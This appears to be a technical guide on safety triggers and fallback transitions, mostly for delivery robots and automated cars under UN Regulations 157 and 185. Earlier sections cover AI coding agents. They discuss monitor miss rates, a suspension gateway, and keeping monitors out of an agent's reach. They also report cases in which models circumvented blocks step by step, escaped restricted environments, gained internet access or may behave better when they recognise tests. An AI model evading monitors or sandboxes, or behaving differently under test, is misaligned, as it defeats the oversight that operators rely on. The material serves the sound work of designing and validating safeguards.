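| Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers | Missed 11%, while the testers missed 86% |
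| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 7% after improvements, down from 12% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for ordinary work because these actions came from real sessions. With only 52 cases, however, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite that change's history.

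In the older system, interrupting less often meant missing more dangerous actions. The fast first stage, used alone, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous ones. A slower second stage reconsidered everything the first had flagged, which cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious each type of error is and how rare dangerous actions are.

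In the experiment with paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than a real developer would. Even so, the result casts doubt on auto mode's fallback, which hands the decision to the human reviewer, who did worse in the experiment.

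A prompt that appears only after repeated blocks might get more attention. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything by reflex. None of the published tests measured this prompt. The prompt would probably work better if it listed the earlier blocks and asked what the agent should do next.

### One row for a coding agent

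The row below is for a hypothetical agent that maintains a web shop. The numbers are illustrative, except for the limit of three consecutive blocks, which comes from Claude Code.

| Field | Coding agent |
|---|---|
| Starting mode | User as approver: the agent edits code, runs tests and updates a test database alone, and a person approves every change to the live shop |
| Trigger | Repeated blocked actions, high spending, an unapproved attempt at an irreversible operation, or loss of logging |
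| Threshold and duration | 3 blocks in a row or 5 in the last 100 actions; £40 on one task; 1 irreversible attempt; 15 seconds without confirmation from the log store |
| Monitor | A gateway on a separate machine that every command must pass through and that the agent cannot configure |
| Deadline | No new actions from the moment of the trigger; everything else within 5 minutes |
| Permitted actions | Complete the current write if it can finish within 60 seconds; otherwise the gateway rolls it back |
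| Notification | The reviewer named on the day's rota gets the trigger, the last 20 actions and all unfinished changes within 1 minute; a named deputy gets them if the reviewer hasn't accepted after 15 minutes |
| End state | Agent paused with its records intact, credentials suspended, and its other processes and scheduled jobs stopped; failing that, the gateway cuts the agent's machine off from the network |
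| Recovery criterion | The reviewer has accounted for every change, found the cause and checked the logging; the agent then gets new credentials and needs approval for its next 20 actions |
| Validation evidence | Trials in a copy of the shop that set off each trigger, including during a write and with the log store disconnected |

The row counts blocks over the last 100 actions because a total for the whole session penalises long tasks. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, an agent that does nothing wrong will still get 20 blocks in 5,000 actions on average. If false blocks were independent, five would occur in about one in 18,000 stretches of 100 actions. But they often aren't independent, since a classifier that lacks information about one of the company's servers may block every request to it. Those blocks would cause a false transition, but would also show the reviewer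 what to fix.

Irreversible operations need a lower threshold. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%, so waiting for a third block would be too risky. The gateway should identify these operations from a fixed list of actions such as deleting a database or sending a payment. If it relied on the classifier instead, a single false block could suspend the agent.

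The threshold is £40 because the limit is £60 per task and the agent could spend another £20 before the transition is complete. The agent can spend up to £2 a minute, the billing figures arrive five minutes late, and the transition may take another five minutes.

The gateway waits for the agent to finish its write before suspending its credentials, because the agent couldn't finish without them. The gateway has a separate credential that it can use only for rolling back changes. It also issues the agent's credentials for five minutes at a time, so they expire by the deadline even if the command to cancel them fails.

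Suspension is a harsh response to a task that merely costs more than expected. The company could add a second row for spending, in which the agent finishes its current step and the user, now a consultant, decides whether to pay for the rest. Lost logging should still lead to suspension, because the reviewer can't account for unrecorded actions.

### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

A monitor's settings, counters and records are often stored in files, which a coding agent can change. The agent might damage them without bad intentions, for example by deleting a log when asked to free disk space, or by restarting the monitor with the wrong settings when asked to repair a failing program. The monitor should therefore run on a machine that the agent doesn't have the credentials to change, and its records should go to a store that the agent can't edit.

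The monitor also needs protection from the agent's explanations. The classifier in Anthropic's engineering post receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's account of why a command is safe. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Without that information, however, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name of a job or made it up.

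Checking actions one at a time can miss their combined effect. OpenAI describes a model that, after being blocked, pursued the same result through further steps that could each look acceptable alone. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the session. The user then examines the session and may let it continue if the alarm was false.

Outside reviewers can find gaps that the operator has missed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. The reviewers found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. An operator can look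 for gaps in monitoring by comparing the number of agent actions that other systems received with the number the monitor recorded.

### OpenAI's pauses and what ended them

OpenAI's July 2026 account describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that the company's tests hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access. The company then turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added the monitor for whole sequences. Finally, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place.

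The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

Replaying real incidents is a good test, but the account gives neither the number of actions the safeguards caught nor the number they needed to catch. A replay also doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so it may pass without incident even if the safeguards did nothing. The severity rating is also debatable. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on its machine, and it failed only because it timed out. A recovery criterion should specify whether assessors rate an action's actual or potential effects.

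OpenAI paused work again after a July incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment. The company separately restricted work that could run code or reach the internet, and decided whether each workload could safely resume.

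The same document contains a rule much closer to a condition-triggered transition. When the monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. But OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern, so an hour could pass between the flag and the pause. The model that published its results without permission took that long to find a weakness in its restricted environment. Pausing automatically at the alert, and giving the teams 30 minutes to justify resuming, would leave less time for harm.

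People made the decisions to pause whole training programmes. OpenAI has committed in general terms to respond, including by slowing or stopping work, whenever proceeding would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", but that condition is too vague to use as a trigger.

OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed, and training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times also reports that OpenAI barred internet access.

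Neither report mentions a measurable recovery criterion. The closest is OpenAI's statement, quoted by The Tribune, that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding this from its monitors. This statement reports a finding instead of setting a criterion, and "trivially" is vague. A measurable criterion might require 299 independent escape attempts after the last repair with no undetected connection to the internet, which would show with 95% confidence that the rate of unnoticed escapes is below 1%. Attempts by copies of the same model probably aren't independent, so the criterion should also require different models and starting points.

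### When a model recognises a test

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real work. A model that can tell the two apart may behave better in tests, in which case a good result is a poor guide to how it will act with a customer's database.

If a model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in all of them, only about 30 of 299 clean results are evidence of how it normally behaves. Thirty successes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, ten times what the full set seems to allow. The testers won't usually know which 30 these are, and running more tests of the same kind may only add more that the model recognises. Tests built from real tasks should be harder to recognise, and close monitoring during limited use provides evidence that doesn't depend on a test.

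Engineers can also test the transition separately from the model. They can disconnect the log store and check that the gateway suspends the agent within the deadline, which it must do whether or not the model detects the test. To check the limit on blocked actions, they can send the gateway a recorded series of commands without running the model. These tests can show whether the gateway responds correctly to the commands it receives, but not how often the agent will attempt something dangerous in real use.

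## Validating triggers and transitions before deployment

Engineers can test the coding agent's gateway with recorded commands because they know how it should respond to each one. They can write similar tests from every row of a specification, since each field implies what the system should do in a particular situation.

### From one row to a list of tests

The delivery robot must stop crossing roads without approval when its visibility estimate is below 75 m, or missing, in three consecutive readings one second apart. It may resume after five minutes above 100 m, a successful self-test and release by the operator. These two rules and the notification field already give a useful set of tests:

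| What the test varies | Input | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Three readings of 74 m | Transition |
| Value | Three readings of 75 m, then three of 76 m | No transition |
| Duration | 74 m, 74 m, 80 m | No transition |
| Duration | 74 m, 74 m, 74 m, 80 m | Transition, which continues despite the last reading |
| Two triggers at once | Fog and an overheating motor, halfway across a road | The robot clears the road, then stops; the later trigger doesn't restart the 20-second deadline |
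| Failed monitor | The estimator stops sending data | Transition after three missing readings |
| Failed monitor | The estimator keeps sending an old reading of 120 m | The same, because the timestamp is out of date |
| Silent operator | No reply for 60 seconds | The robot stays parked and a supervisor gets the alert |
| Return while the cause persists | The operator presses "release" at 90 m | The robot stays parked and shows the reason |
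| Return slightly too early | 105 m for 4 minutes 59 seconds, then "release" | The robot stays parked |

The test at exactly 75 m checks for a common error, in which programmers write "at most" when they mean "below". If the estimator reports tenths of a metre, the tests should use 74.9, 75.0 and 75.1 m. The 74.9 m test would also reveal software that rounds that value up to 75.

Writing the tests can expose gaps in the specification. For example, it may be unclear whether two low readings followed by a missing one should start the transition, because the row could require three failures of the same kind or allow any mixture. The robot's formula resolves this by counting a missing reading as 0 m. Resolving the ambiguity takes much less work before anyone has written the software.

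The number of tests grows quickly when conditions combine. Suppose the robot can be on the pavement, at the kerb or halfway across, the fog can arrive suddenly, gradually or in patches, the estimator can work, stop sending output or freeze, and the operator can answer, ignore the alert or lose the connection. That makes 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen runs can cover every pair of values, such as a frozen estimator with the robot halfway across. But they cover only a third of the combinations of three values, so engineers should add runs for any missing combinations they consider especially dangerous.

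### Testing the specification as well as the system

All these tests are *verification*, which checks whether the robot meets its specification, whereas *validation* checks whether the specification itself is right. The 60 m visibility limit assumes that cars travel at 50 km/h. If cars on one road usually travel at 70 km/h, each covers 78 m during the robot's four-second crossing, and a robot that passes every test in the table could still be hit. Finding this error requires measuring traffic speeds on that road.

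The Cruise taxi would have passed a test that reported a side impact to its software and checked for a pullover.

United Nations Regulation No. 157 contains both kinds of check. Its Annex 5 describes track tests whose pass/fail criteria come solely from the regulation's technical requirements, so these tests can't show that a requirement is too weak. Annex 4 describes an audit in which the manufacturer must show that the system will not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario.

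### Review and formal checks

The easiest method is to have someone who didn't write the row check it for missing values and contradictions. A *model checker*, a program that examines every state a design can reach, can do part of this more thoroughly. If the robot's mode manager has four modes, three estimator conditions, two states each for the motor and the radio link, and a 20-second timer, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 20 = 960 combinations. The model checker can test all of them against rules such as "the robot never starts a crossing while the trigger holds" and "no sequence of events leads from parked to unsupervised delivery without a release".

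Such a check can find a sequence testers probably wouldn't try, such as a restart during the ninth second of a transition. But it assumes the estimator's output is correct. If the estimator reports 120 m in thick fog, the mode manager can follow every rule and still send the robot into the road.

### Simulation

Simulation adds the robot's movement, the traffic and the fog. Engineers can run the same crossing thousands of times with small changes and stage situations that would be too dangerous with real people. Connecting the robot's real computer to the simulated sensors helps reveal failures that depend on timing. The crashes of SOTER's simulated drone, for example, happened because the computer ran the backup controller too late.

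A simulator can also be wrong about the quantity a trigger uses. For example, Conlon and colleagues' surprise index reacted much less strongly to unexpected rough ground on the real robot than in simulation.

Regulation No. 157 therefore requires manufacturers to show that a simulation is valid for the scenario in question and to compare its results with physical tests. It doesn't allow simulation to replace the physical tests in its annexes. For a transition, the comparison should include times as well as outcomes. If the simulated robot parks 15 seconds after fog arrives and the real one takes 19, both meet the 20-second deadline, but the simulation shows a five-second margin when the real robot has only one second.

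### Fault injection

In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately cause a fault and measure the response. They can cut off a sensor's data, freeze it, delay it or shift it by a constant amount. Frozen and shifted data test a monitor better because the values still look plausible. Timing also matters, because a robot that can handle a camera failure on the pavement may not handle one that happens a second into a road crossing.

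A successful result needs two comparison runs. The first leaves out the fault, to check that the transition wouldn't have started anyway. The second includes the fault but disables the response, usually in simulation, to check that the fault would have caused harm. Without the second run, a robot could pass the test only because the fault was harmless.

A result can also depend heavily on the simulator. Jäger and colleagues injected a steering fault in 4,000 simulated runs and saw no failures. If the runs were independent, this would support a failure rate below 0.075% with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to the simulated robot, since the real one strayed far beyond its 1 m limit.

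Under Regulation No. 157, the approval authority must check the response to a fault in at least one unit but must not test several simultaneous failures, so testing combinations is up to the manufacturer. A system with 12 units and five types of fault in each has 60 single faults and 1,650 pairs of faults in different units. A sensible team would start with pairs that share a cause, such as the failure of two cameras on the same power supply.

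### Automated search for failures

Engineers choose most faults and scenarios because they can imagine them causing trouble. An automated search can find others. In *adaptive stress testing*, a program called the adversary learns by trial and error how to make the system fail. At each time step it picks a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, sensor noise or a movement by another vehicle, and the simulator calculates the effect and reports any failure. The adversary earns rewards for causing failures and for doing so with likely disturbances. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that the method doesn't need access to the inner workings of the system under test. Lee and colleagues used it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to find the most likely flight paths that would still end in a mid-air collision.

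To see why likelihood matters, suppose side winds push the robot off a narrow kerb if the gusts over four seconds add up to four units, and each second's gust follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit. One gust of four units followed by calm would push it off, as would four gusts of one unit each. The probability density falls by a factor of e^(*s*/2), where *s* is the sum of the squared gusts. That sum is 16 for the single gust and 4 for the series, so the series is e⁶, or about 400, times as likely. A test engineer might try only the single large gust, whereas the adversary would learn to use the more likely series.

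Trigger tests need a careful definition of failure. An adversary rewarded for collisions will find many ordinary driving errors. To find missed transitions, it needs a reward whenever visibility stays below 60 m for several seconds and the robot starts a crossing. False transitions need a separate search because different disturbances probably cause them.

*Dynasto* (2026) tests automated driving with two kinds of search. An adversary first learns driving behaviour that makes the car under test fail. The method then replays this behaviour from different starting conditions to find failures that didn't occur during training. Finally, it groups failures with similar interactions, which reduces hundreds of cases to a smaller set of patterns. With the same number of evaluations, it found about 60% to 70% more valid failures than an adversary trained with a standard deep Q-network alone. It also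 found about 20% more groups of failures than a method that evolves scenarios.

The 20% figure is probably more useful to a designer, because 50 versions of the same dangerous cut-in may need only one repair. The two percentages come from comparisons with different methods, so they don't measure a single overall improvement.

Failures found in a simulator also need to be confirmed on the real system, where tests are expensive. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses a few real results to learn where the simulator's predictions are wrong, then picks the next real tests by how likely they are to fail and how much they differ from earlier ones. Across driving, robot-arm and four-legged-robot tasks, its method found up to twice as many failures as random selection and other adaptive methods. Twice as many was the best case, so a team can't count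 on halving its testing.

These searches concentrate on the worst conditions they can find, so they don't measure how often a system will fail in use. If a search turns up 170 failures, the team can study each one but can't calculate a failure rate from them. If a search finds nothing, the system may be good or the adversary may be weak. To help tell which, the team can plant a known defect in a copy of the system and check whether the search finds it.

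### Track tests under Regulation No. 157

Closed-track tests use the real vehicle. Annex 5 lets the authority choose the parameters of each test, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to one known speed or distance. Testers may induce errors and bring the car to the limits of its operating range, but they must verify that the car has only the intended fault.

The annex contains a checklist for the handover and the minimum risk manoeuvre. The middle column of the table below gives examples of what a tester could do, and the other two columns follow the regulation.

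| What the authority verifies | How a tester could provoke it | Required behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Planned event | Put a motorway exit on the route | A demand to take over, early enough to stop before the exit |
| Unplanned event | Drive towards roadworks that the system can't handle | A demand as soon as the car detects them |
| Absent or unbuckled driver | Unfasten the belt | A demand |
| Failure | Disconnect a sensor | An immediate demand |
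| Escalation | Ignore the demand | A stronger warning within 4 seconds |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre | Keep ignoring it | Braking to a stop, beginning no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand unless there is a severe failure |
| End of the manoeuvre | Do nothing | The manoeuvre ends only at a standstill or when the driver takes over; hazard lights on at standstill |
| Return | Try to reactivate the system | No reactivation until the next engine start |

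A car that can change lanes must also show that it can do so during the manoeuvre. Other tests check the monitor indirectly. For instance, the car approaches motorcycle and pedestrian targets to show that it detects them at the range its manufacturer has declared.

The annex checks that a manhole cover or small branch does not trigger emergency braking of more than 5 m/s². It has no similar test for needless takeover demands, although the regulation allows authorities to add their own tests.

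Testers run all these tests in conditions that allow the system to be active. For conditions they don't test, the manufacturer has to convince the authority during the audit, so a car could gain approval without having driven through real fog on the track. The annex also doesn't specify how many times to repeat the handover checks. A single success shows that the car can demand a handover, but a car that fails half the time would still have an even chance of passing. Evidence of reliability therefore has to come from the manufacturer's own trials.

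### Trials with people

Having a tester deliberately ignore a demand to take over shows how the car responds, but not how a real driver would respond to the demand. The regulation lists tests with real end users as one way to validate a system, but doesn't specify how many people should take part.

The number of participants matters because each person can be surprised only once. In the takeover experiments, drivers responded about a second faster the second time. If the claim concerns drivers who haven't had a demand for months, 30 participants with ten demands each provide only 30 suitable trials. Thirty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 1% would require 299 participants with no failures, and the team would have to count anyone who never responded as a failure.

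Participants should also resemble the people who will use the system. Young, rested engineers are a poor substitute for drivers returning from a night shift. Remote operators should be tested during a normal shift, while they are busy with other work, because an operator who knows that a fog alarm will come in the next 30 minutes will answer it faster.

### Logging triggers without acting on them

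Before a trigger controls anything, it can run in normal service while the system only records when it would have started a transition. The robot's fog trigger could run this way while an operator approves every crossing. This tests the trigger against dirty lenses, low sun and children waving at the camera, without letting false triggers affect the robot's operation.

The log needs to include an independent measure of visibility, because if the visibility estimator misses a bank of fog, its own log will show clear air. Engineers could count the misses by fitting a separate visibility meter to some of the robots, and reviewers could check a random sample of images from the rest. If reviewers checked only the moments when the trigger fired, they would find false transitions but not missed ones.

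Logged-only operation measures false transitions much faster than missed ones. If dangerous fog occurs once in 1,000 hours, collecting 299 cases takes about 299,000 hours, or 299 days for a fleet of 100 robots working ten hours a day. The same fleet logs 300 hours of clear-air operation in three hours, though all in the same weather.

A log also can't show what would have happened after a transition. If the trigger would have parked the robot at 9:00, the trigger's later signals in the same fog don't count as separate transitions, because the robot would already have been parked. The log doesn't show whether the robot could have parked in time, either. Answering those questions requires real transitions, first on a track and then in supervised service.

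### How Regulation No. 185 combines the methods

Regulation No. 157 prescribes a list of physical tests for one kind of system, while Regulation No. 185 relies on several kinds of evidence that support one another. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management for the system's whole life, and that their test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the parallel global regulation combines virtual, track and real-world tests with a safety case and monitoring after deployment.

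The safety case might claim that a taxi reaches its end state after losing a camera in rain. Simulation could test this across thousands of streets and camera faults. Track tests could show that the simulated braking distances match the real car's, and drives on public roads could show how often rain affects the cameras. The audit would check that the company tests each software version in the same way and investigates failures. If the track results contradict the simulation, the simulated runs also lose most of their value as evidence.

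The assessor then carries out *confirmatory testing*. Proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lets the assessor choose scenarios from the car's operational design domain and its safety case, including some at the edge of the domain or outside it. Tests outside the domain are essential for transitions because a missed transition does its harm there. A related proposal, also recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, would let the assessor request further scenarios and use the confirmatory tests to verify that the manufacturer's own testing is accurate. This verification would not cover real-world drives, because nobody can repeat them exactly.

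Confirmatory tests may be virtual. A late amendment to the global text, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, clarifies that the text's detailed rules for track tests apply when an assessor conducts or requires such tests. An assessor could therefore approve a fallback without seeing the car perform it on a track, which Regulation No. 157 would not allow.

It is unclear how much testing is enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry association, complained to the US road-safety regulator that the draft global regulation contained no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation and could create an open-ended duty to test. The association has an interest in lighter rules and also objected to detailed requirements for simulation. But it is right that, without a clear benchmark, two assessors could demand very different amounts of evidence.

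The guidance accompanying the regulation may not help much. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the testing subgroup couldn't agree on any of several ways to explain the analysis of how critical a scenario is, and proposed deleting the explanation. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the guidance could be adopted in March 2027, about two months after the regulation's expected start.

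### The duty to report failed fallbacks

Testing continues in a sense after deployment, because manufacturers have to report certain occurrences, including a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. According to an SAE proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation doesn't require a report when the vehicle reaches this condition but conflicts occur on the way. If a taxi forced a cyclist to swerve while pulling over and then stopped, the manufacturer wouldn't have to report it under this heading.

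Missed transitions are even harder to capture. If the taxi never detects that it should fall back, it has arguably failed to reach the condition "when necessary", but its software has no record that a fallback was needed. Somebody has to discover the failure from a collision, a complaint or an independent check of the recordings.

Manufacturers also need to report successful fallbacks, because regulators can't calculate a failure rate from the failures alone. Three failed fallbacks in a year would be alarming among 300 attempts but much less so among 300,000. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance contains reporting templates and defines thresholds for critical occurrences.

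The choice of reporting threshold affects what can be learned from the reports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that detecting an ambulance is an unreliable sign of injury, and that a modern automated car may need towing after minor sensor damage. Reports triggered by an ambulance when no one is hurt, or by a tow for minor damage, would be false alarms, and too many of them could make the serious cases harder to find.

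### What a clean test result supports

If the robot's true miss rate is *p*, the probability that it misses no transition in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 299, this is 0.99²⁹⁹ = 4.95%. A miss rate of 1% or more would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so if the robot passes all 299 trials, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, they need 2,995 trials without a miss.

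False transitions can occur at any time during operation, so engineers count hours instead of trials. If false transitions happen independently at a rate of *r* per hour, the probability of none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is 3.0. If a robot runs for 300 hours without a false transition, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about one per 100 hours. Supporting a limit of one per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without one.

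A few failures don't rule out the same claim, but they make it more expensive:

| Failures observed | Trials for a miss rate below 1% | Hours for at most one false transition per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 300 |
| 1 | 473 | 475 |
| 2 | 628 | 630 |
| 3 | 773 | 776 |

The team must pick a row before it starts. Suppose it plans 299 trials, sees one miss and then decides to continue to 473. A robot with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would pass the first stage 5.0% of the time and the extension another 2.6%, for a total of 7.6%, so the claim no longer has 95% confidence.

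A robot's true miss rate must also be well below the claimed limit for it to have a good chance of passing. At 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it would complete 299 trials without a miss only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, it would still fail about one time in four. Planning for 473 or more trials and allowing one miss reduces the risk of rejecting a good design.

### Why the real evidence is often weaker

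The formula assumes independent trials. Suppose the 299 trials are 23 crossings on each of 13 foggy mornings. Crossings on the same morning share the fog, the light and the state of the lens, so their results are correlated. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent trials is the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group.

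| Correlation within a morning | Equivalent independent trials | Highest miss rate still compatible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 93 | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 11% |
| 1 | 13 | 21% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 triples the limit. Adding one crossing on each of 100 further mornings would lower the limit a lot, but adding more crossings on the same mornings would barely change it. Similarly, if an AI agent recognises tests, many of its successes may have the same irrelevant cause.

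Tuning the trigger on the test data is another way to overstate a result. Suppose engineers try ten versions of the monitor, each with a true miss rate of 1%, and keep one that has no misses in 299 trials. A single version has a 5% chance of doing this. If the versions' results are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten does is 40%. Versions tested on the same recordings will usually make similar mistakes, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%.

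There is an exception when engineers tune only a single threshold. If they set it just high enough to catch the hardest of 299 independent fog recordings, theory still supports a miss rate below 1%. Nuclear engineers use the same reasoning when they take the largest of 59 measured errors as a bound. The reasoning fails once the team also adjusts the filter, the duration and the weight of each camera, because the settings can then fit peculiarities of the recordings. It is simpler to set aside some of the data until the design is final.

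Test conditions can also differ from real use. Three thousand trials without a failure in artificial fog provide little evidence about performance in snow. The claim should be limited to specified conditions, and the robot should be allowed to operate only in those.

### Acceptance criteria fixed before testing

The team should write down the acceptance criteria before the first run. Otherwise, a manager who sees one miss in 299 trials will be tempted to call that trial unrepresentative. Regulation No. 157 requires the manufacturer's validation plan to include appropriate acceptance criteria but does not specify their values.

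The permitted miss rate should depend on the harm that misses could cause. If 1,000 robots each meet dangerous fog ten times a year, and one missed transition in 100 leads to a serious collision, a miss rate of 1% would mean 100 misses and one serious collision a year. A rate of 0.1% would mean one serious collision every ten years. If one a year is unacceptable, 299 trials are too few even with no misses, and the team needs 2,995 trials or a stronger safeguard in addition to the trigger.

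For the robot, the criteria could look like this:

| Quantity | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Missed transitions | At most 1 in 4,742 independent fog trials (miss rate below 0.1%) |
| False transitions | None in 300 hours of clear air, spread over at least 30 days and all the intended districts |
| Transition time | Parked within 20 seconds in every trial |
| End state | Never in a traffic lane, including after one injected fault |
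| Operator response | Correct action by at least 95% of operators who haven't practised the alert |
| Return | No return in any test in which a recovery criterion is unmet |

The miss and false-transition criteria have to apply together, because a robot that stays parked would meet the miss criterion and one with no monitor would meet the false-transition criterion. At one false transition per 100 hours, a fleet of 1,000 robots working ten hours a day could have 100 a day, so the company should also check that its operators can handle them.

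The plan should state when testers may discard a run. A broken visibility meter is a fair reason if they notice it before knowing the result. The plan should also cover what happens after a failure. Once the fault is repaired, the team can add the failed case to its permanent test collection, but it restarts the count of successful trials from zero.

### What to retest after an update

A failure-free result applies only to the version that engineers tested. The team cannot repeat 4,742 fog trials after every weekly update, so it needs to know which results each change could affect.

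| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Threshold or duration | Boundary tests; missed and false transitions on recordings that the designers haven't used |
| New version of the visibility estimator | All tests of the monitor, including its error rates and injected faults |
| Camera moved or given a new cover | Measurement error, the safety margin based on it, and drives in fog |
| Heavier cargo box | Stopping distance, transition time and end state |
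| New operator screen or fewer staff | Notification tests and trials with operators |
| Service in another town | Traffic speeds, road widths and weather, then a period of logged-only operation |

The boundary tests at the beginning of this list take seconds, so developers can run them on every update, even one that seems unrelated to fog. For example, a new route planner might use enough computing power to delay the mode manager.

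Engineers can replace many physical trials of the monitor by replaying recorded sensor data through the new version and comparing each decision with the independent visibility record. But once developers have fixed three rounds of misses found in the same recordings, a replay with no misses mainly shows that they fixed those cases. The team should therefore keep adding new recordings and reserve some that developers can't see. Replay also doesn't test the robot's movement, because a recorded car can't react if the new version parks the robot somewhere else.

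Regulation No. 157 contains two rules of this kind. A manufacturer must change the software's identification when an update alters a function that the regulation covers. It must also notify the authority of changes to the sensors or their installation, which are then subject to further assessment. Installation includes the material around a sensor and that material's surface finish, so different paint on a bumper in front of a radar could count as a change.

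Updates to learned software are harder to classify, because retraining can unintentionally change decisions. A Dutch proposal of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would regulate AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's processes, including change control and monitoring, instead of requiring a new approval for each model update. This would let a company distribute a safety repair quickly, but good change control doesn't show that a new model still recognises fog. An update could go ahead without new physical trials if every trigger decision stays the same on unseen recordings. If any of those decisions change, the update should have to meet the original acceptance criteria again before it is deployed.
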